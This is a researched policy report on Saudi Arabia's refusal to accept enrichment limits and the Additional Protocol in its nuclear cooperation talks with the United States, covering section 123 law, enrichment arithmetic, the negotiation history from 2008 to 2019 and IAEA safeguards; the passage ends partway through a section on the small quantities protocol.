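# Saudi Arabia's resistance to enrichment limits in US nuclear negotiations, and what it implies for AI chip sales

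## What a US nuclear agreement controls, and why enrichment matters

For more than a decade the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over the terms on which American companies could sell the kingdom nuclear reactors and fuel. Washington wanted Saudi Arabia to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, since both processes can yield bomb material as well as reactor fuel, and to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear work. Riyadh refused both demands, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), the same differences persisted through the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. The agreement the two governments signed in July 2026 includes neither commitment. It went to Congress in August, and *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block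 Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported on December 1 that the Senate would vote within days on a resolution to block it. Washington also attaches conditions to the advanced AI chips that Saudi Arabia buys from American companies, so the nuclear negotiations are evidence about which terms the kingdom will accept.

### What a 123 agreement permits

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 law that governs American civil nuclear trade, bars major nuclear exports to any country that has no cooperation agreement with the United States. These exports include reactors, their critical parts and their fuel, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress. A 123 agreement allows such trade but doesn't guarantee it, because each export still needs its own license or other authorization. The Department of Energy's *United States and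 Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the Saudi agreement and a companion agreement on inspections as the legal foundation for a multi-billion-dollar partnership.

The statute lists nine requirements for such an agreement. Several deal with theft, resale and military use, but the most important ones here concern inspections and consent.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which consist of accounting and on-site inspections, to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A partner without nuclear weapons has to keep all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whoever supplied it. American material and equipment must stay under safeguards for as long as the partner holds them, even after the agreement ends.

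The consent rule is narrower. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the partner guarantees that it will not enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without prior US approval, and the same goes for material that has passed through an American-supplied reactor. The rule does not reach much further. A country that mined its own uranium and enriched it in its own centrifuges, or in centrifuges from some other supplier, would need no permission from Washington under section 123. A promise never to enrich would close that gap. (American enrichment equipment is a separate matter. Exporters may not ship a major critical component of an enrichment plant unless the agreement specifically names it.)

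An agreement the president submits to Congress takes effect unless Congress blocks it within 90 days of continuous session, a count that excludes long recesses. The first 30 days are for consultation with the foreign affairs committees, and the next 60 are for Congress as a whole. To block the agreement, both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. If the president exempts an agreement from any of the nine requirements, it takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it.

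The nine requirements include neither of the promises that Saudi Arabia refused, so an agreement can omit both and still take the easier route through Congress. The one statutory obstacle is a 2019 provision that requires a report and a 90-day wait when a new partner lacks the Additional Protocol. The president must report on how the agreement would serve US security and not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, and may not send Congress the required proliferation assessment until 90 days later. The US sought both promises as a matter of policy, so a president could drop them.

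### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington nonprofit that opposes the Saudi agreement, notes that a bomb can work with less.

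A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the uranium only a little, so operators connect many of them in a chain, called a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. Operators can use the same centrifuges to go from reactor fuel to weapons material by running the product through again or connecting the machines differently.

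Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) gives the definition: the SWU is the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes, and one unit equals one kilogram of separative work. The kilograms can confuse, since they are not the weight of anything in particular. They fall out of the formula, which Cyclus, a simulator of the nuclear fuel cycle, implements in this form:

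SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste (engineers call it tails) and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material gets purer in either one. The formula compares how well separated the isotopes are after enrichment with how well separated they were before. The feed and tails masses follow from conservation of mass: F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P.

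Take 1 kg of 90% uranium, with natural uranium (0.711%) as feed and waste at 0.3%. The feed comes to 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg, of which 217 kg ends up as waste. V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplied out, before rounding, that gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. The same calculation in stages shows where the work falls:

| Uranium-235 | Uranium remaining | Work so far | Share of total |
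|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The reason is bulk. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% there are 19, and at 20% there are 4. Most of the work consists of getting rid of uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 goes early. (A real weapons program would probably leave richer waste in the last steps, which uses up more of the 5% uranium but takes even less work.)

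A country with a stock of 5% reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work a bomb requires. Plants that supply reactors are also large by the standards of a weapons program. An MIT course note gives the example of an order for 20 metric tons of 3% uranium, which takes roughly 68,000 separative work units (SWU) to fill if the waste is 0.3% uranium-235. The same capacity, starting from natural uranium, could produce about 355 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. That is enough for about a dozen bombs, based on the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium per bomb.

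Centrifuges are also easy to hide. The Arms Control Association notes that they fit in small buildings or underground, and that Iran and North Korea have both shown how hard covert plants are to detect. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel, is the other route to a bomb. It has drawn less attention in the Saudi case, probably because the kingdom has no operating reactor and so no spent fuel.

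### The gold standard

One US approach was to ask partners to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. In its 123 agreement of 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a binding commitment not to have facilities for either on its territory. If it breaks that commitment, the United States may end cooperation and demand its material and equipment back. In August 2010 P. J. Crowley, then the State Department's spokesman, called the agreement "the gold standard," a term still used for it.

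Strictly speaking, the "gold standard" is a binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol as well, perhaps because the UAE had to bring the protocol into force before US exports could begin.

Few countries have followed. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Menton (2026) counts only two of the 26 agreements in force as meeting the standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan. Kerr and Nikitin write that no other US agreement contains the UAE's terms, which would leave only one. In December 2013, the Obama administration decided to consider each country separately. Its 2014 agreement with Vietnam has only a nonbinding line in the preamble about Vietnam's intention to buy its fuel on the international market.

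Supporters of the Saudi agreement argue from this record that the gold standard is a misleading yardstick, and Menton grants that they have a point. The count supports them, but it doesn't reflect differences between partners. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that if Iran obtains a nuclear weapon, Saudi Arabia will have to follow suit, so a Saudi enrichment plant has to be judged partly as a possible route to a weapon. A concession to Riyadh could also weaken the UAE's promise, which gave the gold standard its name, because a side document to the UAE's agreement lets it ask for consultations on amending its terms if another Middle Eastern country gets better ones.

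### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol bans no technology. It widens what inspectors can see, and to follow how, it helps to start with the arrangement underneath.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere in the country, but in practice the government declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. Uranium ore does not count as nuclear material for this purpose, so these inspections do not cover mines. They also do not cover a workshop that builds centrifuges but holds no uranium.

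The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities every year, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an extensive covert weapons program that those visits had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The program was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch 2004). Prewar estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb.

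North Korea was a different sort of failure. Its government did not give timely and accurate declarations and then refused to cooperate, according to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The basic agreement lets the IAEA request a special inspection at an undeclared site, but the agency has seldom done so, and North Korea refused its request in 1993.

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a reform program and sorted the possible remedies by legal authority. Some it could adopt under existing agreements, among them environmental sampling (testing dust and surfaces for traces of nuclear work) and the use of satellite images. Others, the IAEA concluded, needed new authority. The agency's board approved a model text for these in May 1997, and that text is the Additional Protocol. For a country that adopts it, the additions work roughly in this order:

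1. The government reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and on related research and imports, including places where no nuclear material is present.
2. Inspectors can visit those places and any building on a nuclear site. According to NTI, they must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, and as little as two hours when they want to see another part of a site during certain visits already under way.
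3. If something does not fit, the IAEA can ask for what the protocol calls complementary access, which extends to places the government never declared.
4. Inspectors can take environmental samples there, and the protocol also provides for sampling over wide areas to look for undeclared work.

The third item matters most because a government that wants to hide a centrifuge plant will leave it off the declaration. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) finds the Saudi substitute, the 2026 bilateral safeguards agreement, inadequate on this point because it strengthens monitoring only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation.

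Adoption is voluntary. By September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin report, 160 countries had signed a protocol and 146 had one in force.

### Keeping the two conditions apart

Officials and journalists often confuse the enrichment promise, known as the gold standard, with the Additional Protocol. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said at a 2026 press conference that only two American nuclear partners had accepted the protocol. Menton thinks he had confused it with the gold standard. By her count, two partners have accepted the gold standard and only two lack the protocol, and the matching numbers make the mistake easier. The two without the protocol, Argentina and Brazil, take part in their own regional safeguards system with the IAEA. Of the 25 partners in Kerr and Nikitin's table, 23 have a protocol in force.

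The protocol is therefore close to routine for an American partner, and the enrichment promise is exceptional. Measured against ordinary US practice, the missing protocol is the stranger omission from the Saudi agreement. (The agreement's possible path to joint enrichment on Saudi soil is another matter. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.)

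The enrichment promise and the protocol also address different risks. The promise addresses the risk that a government might one day turn a declared plant to weapons, while the protocol addresses the risk of an undeclared plant. Japan has the protocol and also has advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel. A country could equally give up enrichment and refuse the protocol, but inspectors would then have weak means of checking that it had kept its word.

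The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of 48 states that export nuclear technology, does link enrichment to the Additional Protocol. Since 2011, its non-binding guidelines have advised members to supply enrichment technology only to countries that have the Protocol or, until they do, suitable safeguards such as a regional arrangement.

### The treaty and the right to enrich

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988, which legally bars it from building or acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV of the treaty affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with the ban on weapons, but it does not mention enrichment. Members also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

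On one reading, the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers enrichment, because making reactor fuel is part of producing that energy. The purpose must be peaceful and the IAEA must be able to inspect. Iran has argued this for years. The Arms Control Association objects to the Saudi agreement but accepts at least that the kingdom can legally enrich uranium under safeguards.

American officials defended the other reading during the 2013 nuclear talks with Iran. The treaty does not mention enrichment, and they argued that it protects peaceful nuclear energy in general without creating a right to any particular technology.

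The practical difference between the two readings is smaller than it sounds. Neither makes safeguarded enrichment illegal in itself, and it is hard to derive from either a US duty to supply centrifuges. They differ on whether a buyer that accepts the gold standard is surrendering a right that other treaty members keep, as the first reading holds, or accepting a term of sale.

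## 2008 to 2019: Saudi Arabia refuses to give up enrichment

On May 16, 2008, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Saudi Foreign Minister Prince Saud al-Faisal signed a memorandum in Riyadh on nuclear energy cooperation. In it, Saudi Arabia came closer than at any other time in this period to promising the United States that it would not enrich uranium. In the preamble, which the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* reproduces, the Saudi government affirmed its intent "to rely on existing international markets for nuclear fuel services" instead of pursuing enrichment and reprocessing. The US government affirmed that it would support those markets to give the kingdom a reliable supply of fuel. Both governments also acknowledged the "essential role" of safeguards and the Additional Protocol in promoting confidence in peaceful nuclear programs.

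Saudi Arabia had thus signed a memorandum that spoke favorably of both conditions it would later refuse, but the memorandum was nonbinding. Its operative paragraphs list areas for cooperation, such as light-water reactors, training and radiation safety, and forbid nothing. It was to take effect once Saudi Arabia had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which happened on January 13, 2009, according to *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The White House (2008) nonetheless presented the memorandum as proof of Saudi leadership as a "positive non-proliferation model for the region."

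Saudi Arabia dropped an intention that it had stated when it had almost no nuclear program and gave up very little by making the statement. Calling its later refusal a broken promise would therefore be an overstatement.

### The 2012 talks

After the UAE made its pledge in 2009, the US wanted more from other countries seeking nuclear deals. Officials on the National Security Council, which coordinates policy among US agencies, debated whether to require the same pledge from every new partner. They were still debating this when the State Department opened formal talks with Saudi Arabia in 2012, and did not settle on a case-by-case policy until December 2013.

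The United States brought a draft agreement with the nine conditions that section 123 requires. Officials of the National Nuclear Security Administration, a branch of the Energy Department, said that Saudi officials accepted "the vast majority" of the draft's conditions and estimated that about three pages of text remained to negotiate. GAO lists restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing among the unresolved points, along with the Additional Protocol.

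The same officials told GAO that the disagreements also covered provisions the Atomic Energy Act requires, though GAO does not say which provisions. If that is right, Riyadh was resisting both the two extra conditions and part of the legal minimum, which a president can't waive without a vote of Congress.

Saudi Arabia's reasons for balking in 2012 are harder to establish, because GAO's evidence about Saudi views comes from American officials and outside experts. GAO wrote to the Saudi ambassador requesting interviews and got no reply, and the State Department did not respond to repeated requests for help arranging them.

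The two governments held no further formal session for six years, but Saudi nuclear planning continued. King Abdullah had set up an agency to lead it in 2010, the King Abdullah City for Atomic and Renewable Energy (KA-CARE). In September 2014, KA-CARE presented its nuclear plans to US officials at the IAEA's annual conference. It also said that it might use the kingdom's own uranium, a remark that the Congressional Research Service (2020) contrasted with the kingdom's 2008 intention.

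### The 2017 plan and the London talks

In July 2017 the Saudi cabinet approved KA-CARE's plan as the national atomic energy project. The plan called for two large power reactors, investment in small modular reactors and, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), exploration of "fuel cycle options." Exploring those options was a move away from the kingdom's 2008 stated intent not to pursue enrichment, though it was not a decision to enrich. In October 2017 the government invited bids for its first power reactor from the United States and four other supplier countries.

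American firms could not supply a reactor without a 123 agreement, and the US government took up the issue again. Between March 2017 and January 2018, the National Security Council held at least seven meetings on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. The US position appeared to soften in November 2017, when the nominee for the State Department's top nonproliferation post told senators that the gold standard was a "desired outcome" and not a legal requirement.

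US and Saudi officials met in London in March 2018 for a high-level political discussion and a working session for agency staff. The United States still wanted Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and accept a restriction on enrichment and reprocessing. Officials told GAO that the meeting resolved none of the issues left over from 2012 and left the draft unchanged. *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Enrich Uranium* (Bugos, 2019) reported that talks then slowed because Saudi Arabia refused to give up the option of enriching uranium.

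The US then hardened its public position. Mike Pompeo, the new secretary of state, told a Senate committee on May 24, 2018 that the administration had asked the Saudis for a gold-standard agreement, "which would not permit them to enrich." He added that this was all he had asked of Iran as well. A Saudi negotiator who heard the enrichment ban described as desirable in November and as a demand in May could reasonably have concluded that it was open to bargaining.

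Congress made a more lenient agreement harder to pass. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a *Washington Post* commentator, and US intelligence agencies concluded that the crown prince had ordered it. In early 2019, members of both chambers introduced bills that would require closer congressional oversight of any nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia and called for withholding approval until Riyadh was transparent about the killing.

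### Technology approvals before an agreement

While the talks were stalled, American companies were already getting permission to share nuclear know-how with Saudi Arabia. Section 123 doesn't cover technology and assistance, such as blueprints, manuals and consulting. The Energy Department controls these under regulations known as Part 810. The energy secretary can authorize a company to share such technology after the State Department agrees and three other agencies give their views. These authorizations usually don't require a 123 agreement, and Congress does not review them (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

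A company applied for a Saudi authorization in December 2013. In July 2016 the Energy Department returned the application without approving it, because the Saudi government had not responded when the State Department asked it for nonproliferation assurances. Under Rick Perry, President Trump's first energy secretary, the outcome was different. He signed seven authorizations in about fourteen months:

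| Date | Authorizations |
|---|---|
| December 13, 2017 | 1 |
| March 30, 2018 | 1 |
| June 21, 2018 | 2 |
| August 29, 2018 | 1 |
| October 18, 2018 | 1 |
| February 18, 2019 | 1 |

The last two authorizations came after Khashoggi's death. The Department of Energy confirmed the total only in late March 2019, in a statement that Israel Hayom's *US energy chief Perry OKs deal to share nuke tech with Saudis* (2019) and other outlets reported. According to the department's *Statement from DOE Press Secretary on Saudi Arabia* (2019), Perry had issued 37 authorizations covering 16 countries, and the seven for Saudi Arabia included no enrichment or reprocessing technology. The department had kept the details private because the companies considered them proprietary.

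Members of Congress were already suspicious. In February 2019 the House Oversight Committee had disclosed an investigation into allegations that senior officials, including former national security adviser Michael Flynn, had pushed for American companies to build Saudi reactors without a 123 agreement. Committee staff told GAO that they often learned about the Saudi talks from the press or the nuclear industry. One staff member learned of the London meeting from a news article a few days before it took place. When Congress asked for information, officials told one committee that they did not have to brief it because no negotiations were under way. On another occasion, an official declined to answer because negotiations were ongoing.

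The authorizations probably gave away little bargaining power. The Congressional Research Service describes them as permission for civil nuclear discussions, including marketing, in response to the Saudi request for information from suppliers. They transferred no equipment or material, and Riyadh still could not buy an American reactor. But in 2016 the State Department had treated Saudi assurances as a condition even for sharing know-how, and it had to concur in all seven of the later authorizations. Either Riyadh supplied the assurances in the meantime or Washington went ahead without them, and the dates don't show which.

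### The Perry letter

By June 2019 Perry was setting firmer terms in public. He told the House Science Committee that Saudi Arabia would need "a very strong 123 agreement" and that there would be no agreement unless the kingdom signed the Additional Protocol, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Saudia Arabia Needs 'Very Strong 123 Agreement' to Get U.S. Nuke Tech* (2019). On September 4 he wrote to Khalid al-Falih, the Saudi energy minister, that the kingdom would have to sign the protocol and commit "to forgo any enrichment and reprocessing for the term of the agreement," as quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Says Saudis Must Forgo Enrichment for Nuclear Sharing Deal*.

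The last phrase can be read as a concession, because officials had publicly supported a permanent restriction, and a promise for the term of an agreement ends when the agreement does. The letter did not specify how long the term would be, according to a Reuters report in Manila Bulletin's *US senators urge Trump administration to end nuclear talks with Saudis*. GAO took the letter and interviews with former officials as a sign that Washington might accept a temporary limit. The former officials thought a temporary limit could give the United States and other countries time to agree on terms with Riyadh.

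One of the experts GAO interviewed thought a temporary limit would not appeal to Saudi Arabia and would weaken Washington's bargaining position. By the time the limit expired, the kingdom would already have its agreement and whatever nuclear infrastructure the agreement had made possible. This objection seems strong, because leverage in a reactor sale is greatest before the sale, and a temporary limit postpones the argument until afterward.

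Al-Falih lost his post within days of the letter. His successor, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, took over on September 8. The next day he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that Saudi Arabia intended to enrich uranium for its power program, though it was "proceeding with it cautiously." A meeting with Perry planned for later that month in Vienna did not take place. The speech seems to reject the letter, but the prince had been minister for one day and may have been restating what the kingdom already wanted.

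It is also unclear how far the letter represented US policy. The State Department is legally responsible for negotiating 123 agreements, and neither it nor the Energy Department would confirm to GAO that it had authorized the letter. Two Democratic senators, Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the administration to end the talks. In November they and two colleagues asked Perry's successor, Dan Brouillette, whether he agreed with the letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Goals Unclear for Saudi Nuclear Deal*. The disagreements of 2012 were still unresolved in January 2020, though National Nuclear Security Administration officials told GAO that there had been progress because the Saudis now understood the American position better.

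### Equal treatment, and the comparison with Iran

The evidence on the Saudi case comes mostly from speeches and American accounts. Washington was asking Saudi Arabia for a promise that neither the NPT nor US law required and that hardly any other partner had made. The US had accepted a nonbinding statement from Vietnam in 2014, and Saudi Arabia had offered something very similar in 2008.

This is a better argument that the demand was unusual than that it was unfair. The Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) points out that Washington had long denied that the treaty gives anyone a right to enrich. There was also reason to treat Saudi Arabia differently from Vietnam, because King Abdullah in 2009 and Prince Turki al-Faisal, a senior royal, in 2012 had reportedly talked about matching an Iranian bomb.

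The comparison with Iran is stronger. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept its centrifuges and accepted temporary limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. Saudi leaders could fairly ask why a US adversary that had secretly built enrichment plants should be allowed to keep enriching, while a partner with no plants had to promise never to build one. One person GAO interviewed suggested that American officials may have come up with the temporary limit on Saudi enrichment to answer Saudi complaints about the Iran deal.

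The United States and Saudi Arabia were already disputing enrichment in 2012, three years before the Iran deal, so the deal may have hardened the Saudi refusal but can't have started it. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, Pompeo asked both Iran and Saudi Arabia not to enrich uranium at all. The demands were formally equal, but Iran already had centrifuges, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe the deal's limits on enrichment. Iran had also accepted stricter inspections than Saudi Arabia would. It agreed under the 2015 deal to provisionally apply the Additional Protocol, which Saudi Arabia refused to sign.

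### Saudi uranium

Saudi ministers' main public argument for enrichment has been that the kingdom has its own uranium ore. In January 2022, Prince Abdulaziz spoke of a "huge amount of uranium resource," which he hoped would fuel 17 gigawatts of reactors by 2040 and also supply the world market, according to S&P Global (2022). The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia has enough uranium near NEOM to produce nuclear fuel* reported in 2020 that Chinese geologists working with the Saudi Geological Survey had identified three deposits that could yield over 90,000 tonnes. A country with uranium and plans for reactors might well prefer to process the ore at home, for the income and for security of supply.

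The Saudi government's own figures appear in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2022* (2023), part of a series on world uranium known as the Red Book. Between March 2017 and March 2019 the kingdom spent $37 million on exploration and drilled 1,467 holes. It then estimated the uranium in three places:

| Deposit | Ore | Uranium per tonne of ore | Uranium in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghurayyah (granite) | 424 million tonnes | 116 grams | 49,028 tonnes |
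| Jabal Sayid (granite-related) | 34 million tonnes | 415 grams | 14,135 tonnes |
| Thaniyat Turayf (phosphate) | 178 million tonnes | about 82 grams | 14,551 tonnes |

The three deposits total about 77,700 tonnes, which is fairly close to the Chinese estimate and plenty for the reactors in the 2017 plan. The Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that each gigawatt of capacity needs about 150 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Two 1.4-gigawatt reactors would therefore need about 420 tonnes a year, and the deposits hold about 185 years' supply for them, before losses in mining and processing. The same uranium could fuel 17 gigawatts for about 30 years.

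But the uranium would be hard to extract. At Ghurayyah, each kilogram is spread through more than eight tonnes of granite, and a mine supplying just those two reactors would have to dig and process at least 3.6 million tonnes of rock a year. The Red Book classes all the Saudi uranium as unconventional, meaning it is very low-grade or recoverable only as a minor by-product. Press reports in 2023 quoted the book as finding that the deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine. Those words are not in the chapter on Saudi Arabia, but its figures also suggest that mining would be uneconomic.

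Saudi Arabia could reasonably reply that it might recover uranium at a tolerable cost as a by-product of mining other materials. Ghurayyah also contains about a million tonnes of niobium oxide and three million tonnes of zirconium oxide, and the phosphate could be used in fertilizer. The estimates may also improve. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, hopes to sell the kingdom reactors, and its newsletter *Money Flows Back Into Uranium* reports that the next edition of the Red Book raised the Saudi total because of Jabal Sayid.

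Even cheap ore would only give Saudi Arabia a reason to mine, because a country that mines uranium doesn't need to enrich it. Kazakhstan, Australia, Namibia, Canada and Uzbekistan produced 81% of the world's uranium in 2020, and none of them operates a commercial enrichment plant at home. Saudi Arabia could sell concentrate and buy finished fuel, much as it said it would in 2008. When the Red Book was compiled, the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. Domestic uranium therefore explains very little of the refusal, even if the deposits are as good as the ministers hope.

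### Permanence, and the weapons option

A promise never to enrich would have bound every future Saudi government, whatever Iran or other countries in the region did later. It would also have given the kingdom a permanently lower status than countries that keep the option. Saudi leaders may have cared a great deal about this status, although the evidence is mostly indirect. The UAE, a smaller power, cared enough about its relative standing to secure the right to seek new terms if a neighbor got better ones.

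If permanence had been the main obstacle, the temporary limit in Perry's letter should have opened a way forward, but no Saudi official is on record as accepting it. The offer may have been too vague or come from the wrong department. The lack of any recorded acceptance is also consistent with a government that wanted the ability to enrich uranium fairly soon.

Saudi leaders have given the most obvious reason for refusing to give up enrichment. In March 2018, the same month as the London talks, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS's *60 Minutes* that his country did not want a nuclear bomb, but that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible." Other senior officials made similar statements that year. In September 2023, the crown prince again told an interviewer, this time on Fox News, that if Iran got a weapon, Saudi Arabia would have to get one too. Official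 policy throughout has been that the nuclear program is limited to peaceful purposes. These statements and that policy would be consistent if Saudi Arabia had no weapons program but wanted to be able to start one.

How soon "as soon as possible" would be depends largely on whether Saudi Arabia already has an enrichment plant. If it started from nothing after an Iranian test, it would need years to build centrifuges and learn to run them, whereas with a working plant it would already have most of the machinery. By the formula given earlier, a plant just big enough to fuel the two large reactors in the 2017 plan would use about 260,000 SWU a year to enrich 420 tonnes of natural uranium to reactor grade (5%). The same amount of enrichment work could instead turn natural uranium into nearly 1,400 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, enough for almost 50 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure.

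People who have followed the program disagree about how literally to take the statements. Three of the people GAO interviewed regarded them as messages to Iran, and three others said lower-ranking Saudis had also shown openness to pursuing weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Status of the Front End of Saudi Arabia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* interprets Saudi work on uranium mining and milling as a long-term hedge against a nuclear-armed Iran. Brad Sherman, a Democrat who sponsored one of the House bills, told Bugos that the kingdom wanted enrichment so it could build nuclear weapons.

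The hedge accounts for more of the record than the other explanations do. It explains why Riyadh wanted to enrich even though its ore was poor and fuel was available abroad. It would also explain why Riyadh resisted wider inspections, which a desire to use domestic uranium or to be treated equally under the treaty does not. Status and parity with Iran probably mattered too, and a government with all these motives would have behaved in much the same way. The record doesn't prove an intention to build a bomb, and a leader who wants to deter Iran has good reason to talk as the crown prince did.

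### "The entire nuclear fuel cycle"

Prince Abdulaziz had already said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle," from producing uranium to enriching and using it. On January 11, 2023, he told a mining conference in Riyadh that Saudi Arabia would use its own uranium for "the entire nuclear fuel cycle," including the production of yellowcake (the concentrate that comes from processed ore), low-enriched uranium and finished fuel. Caggiano (2023), in *Saudi Arabia Aiming for Complete Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, reported that the fuel would be for export as well as for Saudi reactors. Two years later, the prince told a conference in Dhahran, "We will enrich it and we will sell it," according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia plans to enrich and sell uranium, energy minister says* (2025).

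The 2023 statement was less rigid than it sounds. According to Naar (2023), *Saudi Arabia plans to use domestic uranium for entire nuclear fuel cycle*, the prince also spoke of "joint ventures with willing partners" and of keeping to international commitments and transparency standards. He offered no limit on enrichment, but he left American negotiators room to discuss who would own and run the plant.

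## 2005 to 2024: Saudi Arabia and international nuclear inspections

Saudi Arabia resisted nuclear inspections before it had any dispute with Washington over enrichment. In June 2005, seventeen years after joining the NPT, it was about to sign its first safeguards agreement with the IAEA and wanted to attach a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections in countries with little or no nuclear material. The European Union asked Riyadh to let inspectors in even if it signed the protocol, as a "gesture of good faith". EU diplomats told the news agency AFP that Saudi Arabia would do this only if the other countries with such protocols did the same.

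The IAEA had also seen press reports of a small research reactor in the kingdom and asked about them on June 9. Kurdi (2005), the Saudi ambassador to the agency, replied the next day in *Communication from the Resident Representative of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* that Saudi installations held no nuclear material. He wrote that the supposed reactor was a hospital cyclotron, a machine that makes isotopes for medical treatment.

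The United States, the EU and Australia had all resisted the exemption, according to AFP's *UN Atomic Agency Signs Limited Inspection Agreement With Saudi Arabia* (2005), though diplomats did not regard the kingdom as a direct proliferation threat. The IAEA's board still approved it on June 16. Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections* reported that the board had no choice because the protocol was still on offer. At the same meeting, the board agreed that such protocols were "a weakness of the safeguards system," the Arms Control Association reported. That September the board tightened the standard text, which made Saudi Arabia the last country to get the old version.

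### What the protocol suspended

In Part I of its safeguards agreement, Saudi Arabia accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Part II sets out how the IAEA checks that material through accounts, reports and inspections. The protocol, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009), suspended all of Part II except five articles. One of the five required Saudi Arabia to report uranium and thorium imports and exports to the agency, which it could do in a single annual report.

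The old text therefore left the IAEA with a promise and almost no way to check it. A country with the old protocol did not even have to give the agency an initial list of its nuclear material. The revised text of 2005 restored that list and made inspections possible again. The differences between the arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Initial report on nuclear material | Inspection of declared material | Access to undeclared sites | In force for Saudi Arabia |
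|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original small quantities protocol | No | No | No | 2009 to 2024 |
| Revised small quantities protocol | Yes | Possible | Very limited | Never |
| Full safeguards agreement | Yes | Routine | Only by special inspection | Since December 31, 2024 |
| Full agreement plus Additional Protocol | Yes | Routine | Yes | Never |

The IAEA eventually stopped drawing any conclusion about countries that kept the original text. Its director general explained in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that the agency could not reach a credible conclusion without the initial report or the right to verify.

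### The reactor in Riyadh

Under its own terms, the protocol would end if Saudi Arabia built a nuclear program. It would lapse once the kingdom held more than small amounts of nuclear material or put any such material into a "facility," a term that covers every reactor. Saudi Arabia also had to give the IAEA six months' notice before doing so.

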